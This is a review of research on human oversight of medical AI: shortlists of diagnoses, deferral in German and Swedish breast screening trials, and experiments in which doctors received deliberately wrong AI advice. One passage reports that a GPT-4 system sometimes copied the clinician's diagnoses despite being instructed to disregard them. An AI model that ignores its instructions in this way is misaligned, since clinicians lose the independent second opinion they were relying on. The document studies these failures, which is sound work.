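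Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of image task. The method usually kept harm below the limit, but every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit, so an organisation that chose this limit would have to accept lower accuracy.

### Does a binding list take away the override?

An overseer with a binding list can choose among the AI's suggestions but cannot reject them all. This is hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output. A binding list also removes a protection against unforeseen failures. If a new disease appears that was not in the model's training data, no list will include it, and doctors who recognise it will be unable to record it.

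The argument for making people choose from the shortlist is that free choice causes harm too, and a binding list at least lets an organisation decide in advance how much harm to accept. A hospital that lets its doctors override the model freely may never learn how many correct answers they reject. The argument is strongest for routine tasks in which the person sees only what the model sees and the cases change little. It is weaker in medicine, where the limit on harm holds only on average, depends on an assumption about human behaviour, and no longer holds when the patient population changes.

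A hospital could instead let doctors leave the list if they give a reason, and check the results. The break-even rule for overrides applies here too. Suppose 5% of lists lack the right diagnosis, and doctors find it themselves in 40% of those cases. Letting them leave the list then improves accuracy as long as they abandon a right answer on the list in fewer than about 2.1% of the remaining cases. This margin is narrow, so the hospital would need to measure whether its doctors stay within it.

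### Taking the cost of errors into account

A shortlist gives no probabilities, so a doctor cannot tell from it how to weigh the options. Hullman and colleagues point out that there is no single best way to use one for someone who wants the best result on average. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best strategy for someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst result is to compare each action's worst outcome across the listed answers and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

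If the list contains reflux and acute coronary syndrome, sending the patient home could be fatal, while a heart test does little harm in either case, so the rule recommends the test. Someone must first state how bad each outcome is. Unlike the threshold rule for the sepsis alarm, this rule doesn't account for how likely each listed diagnosis is, so it can lead to many unnecessary tests.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate among patients who receive the same decision. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, the shortlist omits the right diagnosis for 50 of them, and the clinic sends 100 patients home. All 50 could be among those 100. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) makes the guarantee hold separately for each action, so it applies both to the group the clinic sends home and to the group it tests.

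Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, go further by using the loss from each error to choose both the list and a recommended action. They build on Wang and Dobriban (2026), who choose lists and actions together to minimise the worst expected loss in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. Five clinicians helped Li and Yu set the losses and the limits on error. For a patient with melanoma, the loss is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for urgent specialist care. Li and Yu also penalise lists that lead to a harmful action, and the penalty grows with the predicted probability of a severe disease.

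On chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, this reduced the share of severe cases that received a harmful recommendation from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average penalty across all patients rose from 0.39 to 1.18, presumably because more of them received cautious care they did not need. Always taking the safest action would have produced an average penalty of 2.94. The results depended heavily on the clinicians' figures. When Li and Yu halved the penalties for harmful actions, the error rate was 3.05%. The lists were also long, averaging about six of the eight possible diagnoses for skin lesions, so the recommended action was more useful than the list.

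Li and Yu tested the method only on existing images, and a low error rate in such a test can be due to chance. Their procedure therefore certifies a limit on the error rate only if there are enough severe cases. It certified a 5% limit for the X-rays and the skin lesions, but not a 1% limit. For the X-rays, a 1% limit would have required 1,233 severe cases even if the method had made no errors, and they had 366.

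The procedure also did not certify the 5% limit for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer with only 42 cases in the data. The software made no harmful recommendations in those cases, but with so few, the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6% after correcting for the number of claims tested. A hospital could not solve this by excluding patients with this cancer, because it does not know who they are until after the diagnosis.

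## Breast cancer screening: software that advises only when it is confident

Software can leave uncertain cases to people, which is called deferral, instead of giving doctors a long shortlist. One of the largest tests of deferral in routine care took place in Germany's breast cancer screening programme.

### Double reading

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images, two of each breast. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, 118 had their scans discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

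Screening misses some cancers even when two readers check each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from 2011 to 2016 in which the programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening does not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round. Some interval cancers grow quickly after a clear scan, while others were visible but the readers overlooked them. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, and most of the scans are normal.

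### Labels, silence and second looks

The German study, PRAIM, tested a commercial product called Vara MG. The software gives each scan a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious) and compares that score with two cut-offs (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

- Below the lower cut-off, the software labels the scan "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
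- Between the two cut-offs, it gives no advice.
- Above the upper cut-off, it stays silent at first. If the radiologist calls the scan normal, an alert marks the suspicious region and asks for a second look. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert.

Of the scans read with the software, 59% fell into the first group, 39% into the second and 1.5% into the third.

The second-look prompt is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves before they see the AI's answer. But radiologists see the "normal" label before they open the images. The system therefore protects their independent judgement on scans it flags as suspicious, but not on scans it labels normal.

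### What each cut-off does

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this approach, which they called decision referral, on past German scans. The software was less accurate than the average radiologist when it had to judge every scan, but more accurate on the scans where it was confident. As a result, radiologists and software did better together than either did alone.

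The table applies the results from two screening sites to an imaginary 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that double reading would find. It shows how one of the two readers performs. A false alarm here is a healthy woman's scan that this reader would send to a conference.

| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | Scans correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 77 | 6,600 | – |
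| Main setting | 61 | 5,700 | 63% |
| Lower cut-off raised | 70 | 4,800 | 74% |
| Lower cut-off lowered | 54 | 6,700 | 45% |
| Upper cut-off raised | 70 | 5,000 | 63% |
| Upper cut-off lowered | 56 | 6,300 | 63% |

Raising the lower cut-off labels more scans "normal", which saves work and avoids false alarms, but more scans with cancer also get that label. Lowering the upper cut-off triggers more second looks, which find more cancers but also send more healthy women's scans to a conference. Moving the two cut-offs closer together gives the software more influence and leaves fewer scans to people.

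Accuracy alone cannot determine the best setting. Raising the lower cut-off from the main setting leads to 9 more missed cancers and about 900 fewer false alarms. A programme therefore has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one cancer, as a hospital does when it calculates the net benefit of a sepsis alarm.

These results come from a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every "normal" label and every alert, so it could not show how they would actually respond.

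### Learning when to defer

It is hard to choose reliable cut-offs from past scans when few of them show cancer, because several pairs of cut-offs can work equally well on those scans but differently on new ones. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) had 12,169 British scans for choosing cut-offs, of which only 243 were from women with cancer.

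CoDoC was developed mainly at Google and DeepMind and was published in a journal in 2023. For each score the AI can give, it estimates how likely the AI is to be right and how likely the clinicians are. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, so that a few unusual cases have less influence, and defers to the clinicians wherever the estimates favour them. The developer sets how much weight finding a cancer gets compared with avoiding a false alarm.

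On past British scans, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while finding as many cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In a test on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, however, no deferral rule based on confidence could have significantly improved results for two of the five AI products. Deferral helps only when the confidence score separates the cases the AI gets wrong from those it gets right.

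A later Dutch study measured the software's uncertainty separately from its estimate of the risk of cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past scans, including 332 with cancers that radiologists had found. The software decided on its own only when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest, about 62% of all scans. Healthcare in Europe reports that the software would have cleared one of the 332 scans with cancer. Verboom told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that some women might one day, though not yet, go home without a radiologist seeing their scans.

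### PRAIM's results and the problem of choice

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the Vara viewer or their usual one. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the Vara viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. Both readers used the software for only 41% of the AI group.

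The choice of viewer was not random. The older viewers had a zoom function that the Vara viewer lacked for part of the study, and notes made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the conference. Some radiologists read the scans labelled "normal" in Vara and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore contained more easy scans, which made the software look less useful than it was.

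Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by taking into account which radiologists read each scan and whether the software had labelled it "normal". They gave the most weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
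| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%, and about the same number of recalls. The conclusions depend heavily on the correction, which more than doubled the difference in detection and removed a substantial increase in recalls.

Several checks supported the correction. In one, the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the plausible range extended to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias large enough to explain much of the gain. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara. PRAIM is good evidence that the software can work in routine screening, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

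### What the second looks found

The prompts can be followed from the software's score to the diagnosis.

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Scan scored above the upper cut-off | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the scan normal and saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

The software interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1 in 100 scans, and about 1 prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. The prompts were a much lighter burden than a typical sepsis alarm.

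Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the benefit, because the other radiologist could have sent some of the same scans to a conference without the prompt. The published counts do not show how often that happened.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts, slightly more than half. Some rejections spared healthy women further tests, and others may have left a cancer undetected. If 2% of the rejected prompts concerned a real cancer, the radiologists would have dismissed about 23 cancers. Only follow-up over several years can show how many they actually dismissed.

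A programme could reduce this risk by sending every scan with a rejected prompt to a conference. In PRAIM, this would have added at most 1,156 conferences to the 32,341 held in the AI group, an increase of under 4%. A radiologist could then no longer dismiss a prompt alone, but people would still make the final decision.

A prompt only directs the radiologist back to the same images. The ScreenTrustMRI trial instead offered some women an MRI scan, which can reveal a cancer that is invisible on a mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI had rated as high-risk. Those who had the additional MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

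Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Of the 1.0 extra cancers found per 1,000 women in PRAIM, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some would never have become dangerous, and treating those exposes women to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The increase in invasive cancers found, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### MASAI: one reader or two

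The Swedish MASAI trial instead used AI software, Transpara, to give every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared a scan by itself.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists could see the score from the start. The researchers wanted it to produce a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would be more careful with high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious regions on scans with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their reading.

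Unlike PRAIM, MASAI randomly assigned women to the two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
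| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim without proving that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI also required 44% fewer readings, so it could relieve a shortage of radiologists even if it does not reduce interval cancers.

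Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, so finding more cancers raises it even if some would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared as interval cancers during the follow-up. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. Results from the next round should help to show how many belong to each group. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and low-grade cancers in situ did not increase.

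MASAI tested the score, the marks and the choice between one and two readers together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It also involved only 16 radiologists in one region of Sweden, with one make of scanner. A larger trial, costing £10 million, has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

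### Do readers relax when the software says "normal"?

Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on scans without advice. The label is meant partly to save time on easy scans, but a hurried reader may miss a cancer that the software also missed. In one experiment, radiologists often followed AI ratings that were deliberately false.

PRAIM allows a rough check because the software also scored the control group's scans. In the AI group, screening found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled "normal", or one in about 7,700. In the control group, it found 25 among 107,164 scans that met the same criterion, or one in about 4,300. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the AI group's "normal" scans, 16 more than they did.

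This is consistent with relaxed reading, but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomised. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of these women than radiologists in the control group did, which does not suggest inattention. Even if relaxed reading explained all 16 cancers, the loss would be much smaller than the number of cancers found after second looks.

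MASAI provides stronger evidence on the overall effect because it measured interval cancers, which may include cancers that a relaxed reader missed. The trial found no sign of an increase in them. Its radiologists also did not always follow high scores. They were told to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

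A screening programme could go further and stop having radiologists read scans labelled "normal". In PRAIM's AI group, reading these scans led to 1,905 recalls but detected only 20 cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven overall. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read them, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group and detection still 16.7% higher. But human reading also protects against failures that have not happened yet, such as the software misjudging images from a new scanner. A programme that stopped reading these scans routinely could keep some of this protection by having radiologists read a random sample without seeing the label.

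### Who controls the cut-offs?

A radiologist in PRAIM could reject any label or prompt but could not change the cut-offs. The developers had set them using past German scans, aiming to label about 60% as "normal" and trigger the prompt for 1.5%. A radiologist who distrusted the software on dense breast tissue could not set it to give advice on fewer of those scans.

A good reason not to let each radiologist choose a cut-off is that someone who reads 5,000 scans a year sees only about 30 women with cancer, too few to tell whether the cut-off is too high. The programme has data from many readers and can follow women for years. A shared cut-off also treats women equally, as a shared cut-off for a sepsis alarm does for patients.

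A cut-off that works for a whole country may be wrong for one site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a test of Google's software at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where the new scans differed from earlier ones and the researchers had to recalibrate the cut-off. In MASAI, the developer had calibrated the software to give about 10% of scans the highest score, but only 7.2% received it.

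Another NHS study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used a separate cut-off for each screening centre. The developer used 10,000 local scans to choose the cut-off that would give the best recall rate for that centre, and said it would do the same before any use in the programme. This adapts the software to local patients and scanners, but it lets the company decide the trade-off between extra recalls and cancers found. A screening centre could keep control by deciding how many extra recalls it would accept to find one more cancer, then asking the developer for the matching cut-off.

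Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and after an update the same score may no longer mean the same risk. Missed cancers take even longer to show up than cases missed by a sepsis alarm, so a screening centre should test each new version on past scans with known outcomes before radiologists use it.

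## Doctors given wrong advice: what controlled experiments found

In routine screening, it can take years to learn whether a radiologist was right to reject the software's advice. To get an answer sooner, researchers give doctors cases with known diagnoses, make some of the AI's advice wrong on purpose, and measure how much worse the doctors do. Four such experiments have appeared since 2023, and two also tested a remedy.

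### False ratings on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings in breast images (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last row of the table combines the first two rows, weighted by their shares of those 40 mammograms.

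| Radiologists' correct ratings | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| When the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Overall | 62% | 64% | 71% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the first two groups would have done better by always accepting them. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did only slightly better than the suggestions. That group had only five members, compared with 11 in each of the others, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). All three groups also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they both over-relied and under-relied on the advice.

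The fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 40.

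In a smaller 2026 study that did include an unaided baseline, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026). When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers spent less time looking at these cancers when the AI had not marked them. Missing marks can therefore mislead readers, as false ones can, which is a reason for concern about "normal" labels in screening.

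### Physicians trained in AI literacy

The EU's AI Act relies on trained overseers who are aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had this kind of training. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

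Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps.

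The physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The altered advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the whole difference came from those cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower.

The result shows that physicians can be misled even after training. It doesn't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have scored even lower. The trial also didn't measure how physicians performed without advice, so the 14-point difference includes the benefit that the other group got from good advice.

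### A traffic light beside the advice

The same group then tested a nudge, a change in how information is presented that steers people while leaving every option open. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained planted errors for every physician.

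One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a reminder to expect some errors. Beside each recommendation, the second group saw an accuracy rating for that case, averaged from three language models of different families, and a traffic light in the matching colour. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

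Only one of the nudge's two parts, the case-by-case rating with its traffic light, shows the doctor which answer to doubt. The light is a second opinion from three other models, and much of the gain may come from that extra information. Qazi and colleagues tested both parts together, so their trial cannot show how much each contributed. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the physicians also rejected more good advice.

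The light may work less well on real errors. The researchers wrote the planted errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar data may naturally make many of the same errors, and a doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could test this by collecting real errors from its own system and counting how many the other models flag.

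### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice when an AI began to malfunction (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians.

Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They listened to each recording, looked at a visual display of the sound and received advice from an AI. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers by hand. The advice was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the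 display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen, classify the recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers expected this procedure, called cognitive forcing, to help participants catch the AI's errors.

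Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have given 50%. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed its advice 42% of the time. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall.

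At every stage, participants were less accurate than either the AI or the unaided answers, but never both. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks they beat the AI but did worse than the unaided answers.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

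Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference in how the two groups' scores changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, but the gap in the last block alone has a plausible range of about −2 to 27 points, calculated from the published spread of scores. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a large benefit from answering first, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

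### Why doctors doubted themselves before the AI

The participants who answered first must have given up many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's stated accuracy of 96% led participants to assume they had misheard when they disagreed with it.

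Some arithmetic shows how even a careful doctor could reach the wrong conclusion. Let *d* be the share of recordings the doctor classifies correctly alone, and *a* the share the AI classifies correctly. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is the AI is

*a*(1 − *d*) / [*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)].

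The table applies this to an imaginary doctor who is right 75% of the time.

| | AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated in the instructions | 96% | 2.7 | 89% |
| First block | 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Second block | 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Third block | 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| Fourth block | 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

A doctor who believes the stated figure should usually side with the AI in a disagreement, but that policy works only in the first block. The doctor also gets little warning that it has stopped working. Disagreements rise from about three in ten in the first block to four or five in ten in the second, which could easily be chance, and the increase doesn't show whether the AI or the doctor has got worse. A hospital that shows its doctors an outdated accuracy figure could mislead them in the same way.

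Seeing the right answers afterwards may not be enough for doctors to learn when an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classification of each patient and how the patient fared with or without a treatment, but struggled to learn from results that contradicted the AI. People also sometimes accept advice they trust less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

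One limit of the heart-sound experiment is that all participants went through the blocks in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched sounds and displays, and either could have caused the results in that block. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. None of the participants could examine a patient or order another test.

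Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the task of detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor many patients at once. For example, if a hospital confirmed the diagnoses of 100 patients and found that the AI had been right about 60, the AI's true accuracy would probably be between 50% and 70%, clearly below 96%. A doctor who saw ten patients might not notice the problem.

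### Does it help to answer first?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects accuracy, because advice that comes first can anchor doctors, drawing their attention to whatever supports it. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and others after. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either the physicians or the public, consistent with the overall result of the heart-sound experiment.

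The two studies conflict on whether people defer less to the AI when they commit to a diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues measured the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. This share was generally higher when the AI's suggestion came first, and 19 percentage points higher among physicians who saw a written explanation. They therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion. In the heart-sound experiment, however, doctors who committed first followed more of the wrong advice in the last block.

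The physicians' results in the skin study are weak evidence for or against deference to AI because the task was so hard for them. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Physicians who could not recognise a condition would get it wrong whenever the AI did, whether or not they believed the AI, so some of the errors counted as deference reflect a lack of knowledge.

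The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that wrong advice barely reduced the physicians' accuracy. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions on average. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician would have answered only about 0.3 of those cases correctly without advice, so there were few correct answers for the wrong advice to change. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, nevertheless describes expertise as a "firewall" against bad advice.

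In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis of a case with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI's answer came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The trial had no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about 87%, so following it usually helped. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well clinicians catch errors.

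Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer can anchor the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI had instructions to disregard the clinician's answer but sometimes followed it anyway. If a hospital wants an independent second opinion from the AI, its software should therefore withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

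The clearest evidence for answering before seeing the AI's advice comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found a benefit, but the heart-sound experiment did not. This may be because the teachers had to produce a plan and a rationale, while the doctors only chose between "normal" and "abnormal". A written rationale gives people something to compare the advice with. This explanation is a guess, because the teachers' study did not measure which mental process produced the benefit.

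Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect people from its errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, measured accuracy before and after participants saw the AI's decision and a heatmap (an image that highlights the areas the AI relied on). Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

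Another argument for asking doctors to answer first is that it keeps them practising. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists who started using AI to find growths called adenomas in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the decline. If the loss of skill is real, cognitive forcing could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve decisions in current cases.

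### Explanations and evidence without a verdict

Developers often add explanations so that overseers can check the AI's reasoning. These explanations can fail because software usually generates them after the prediction, to support it. In one case in Xu and colleagues, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model then described the mole's shape and colour as signs of cancer.

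Members of the public followed such explanations too readily. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, because they made people follow the advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

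The evidence on whether explanations of AI advice help doctors is mixed. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians in the skin study did best with a prediction alone, but their lead over the group with written explanations could be due to chance. Written explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer in line with their accuracy, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with plain AI advice and 82.7% accurate with explained advice; 34 improved with the explanations and 20 got worse.

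Another option is to show evidence without a recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this with 290 members of the public, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants had no AI, and some could explore evidence for and against the theme but saw no recommendation. Others saw an AI's recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives.

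Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people required did. Benk and Miller measured it with a quantity from signal detection theory called the criterion:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower *c* means the person accepts a theme on weaker evidence. Recommendations lowered *c* by about 0.2, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For someone who accepts 60% of real themes and 10% of false ones, a drop of 0.2 with no change in skill would raise these shares to about 67% and 14%.

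People who saw only evidence did not differ significantly from those without AI. But the range around their estimated shift of 0.09 includes 0.2, so the advantage over plain recommendations is uncertain. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, versus 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation. If the result carries over to medicine, showing only evidence would change the kinds of errors doctors make more than the number. This could still be useful where a false alarm and a missed disease do very different amounts of harm. The heart-sound experiment tested only recommendations, so it does not show whether its participants would have done better with evidence alone.

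### Is it automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the conclusion that these doctors suffered from automation bias. They argue that wrong information from any source misleads people. A wrong statement in a textbook or from a colleague may also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. An experiment that compares right AI advice with wrong AI advice shows that the content of the advice affects doctors' decisions, but not that the effect is larger because the advice came from a machine.

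To measure how much of the harm from wrong advice is specific to AI, an experiment needs a group that gets no advice and a group that gets the same wrong advice from a human source. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly without advice, 52% with wrong advice from a colleague and 50% with the same advice from an AI. The AI's wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, but only 2 of those points are due to the advice coming from an AI.

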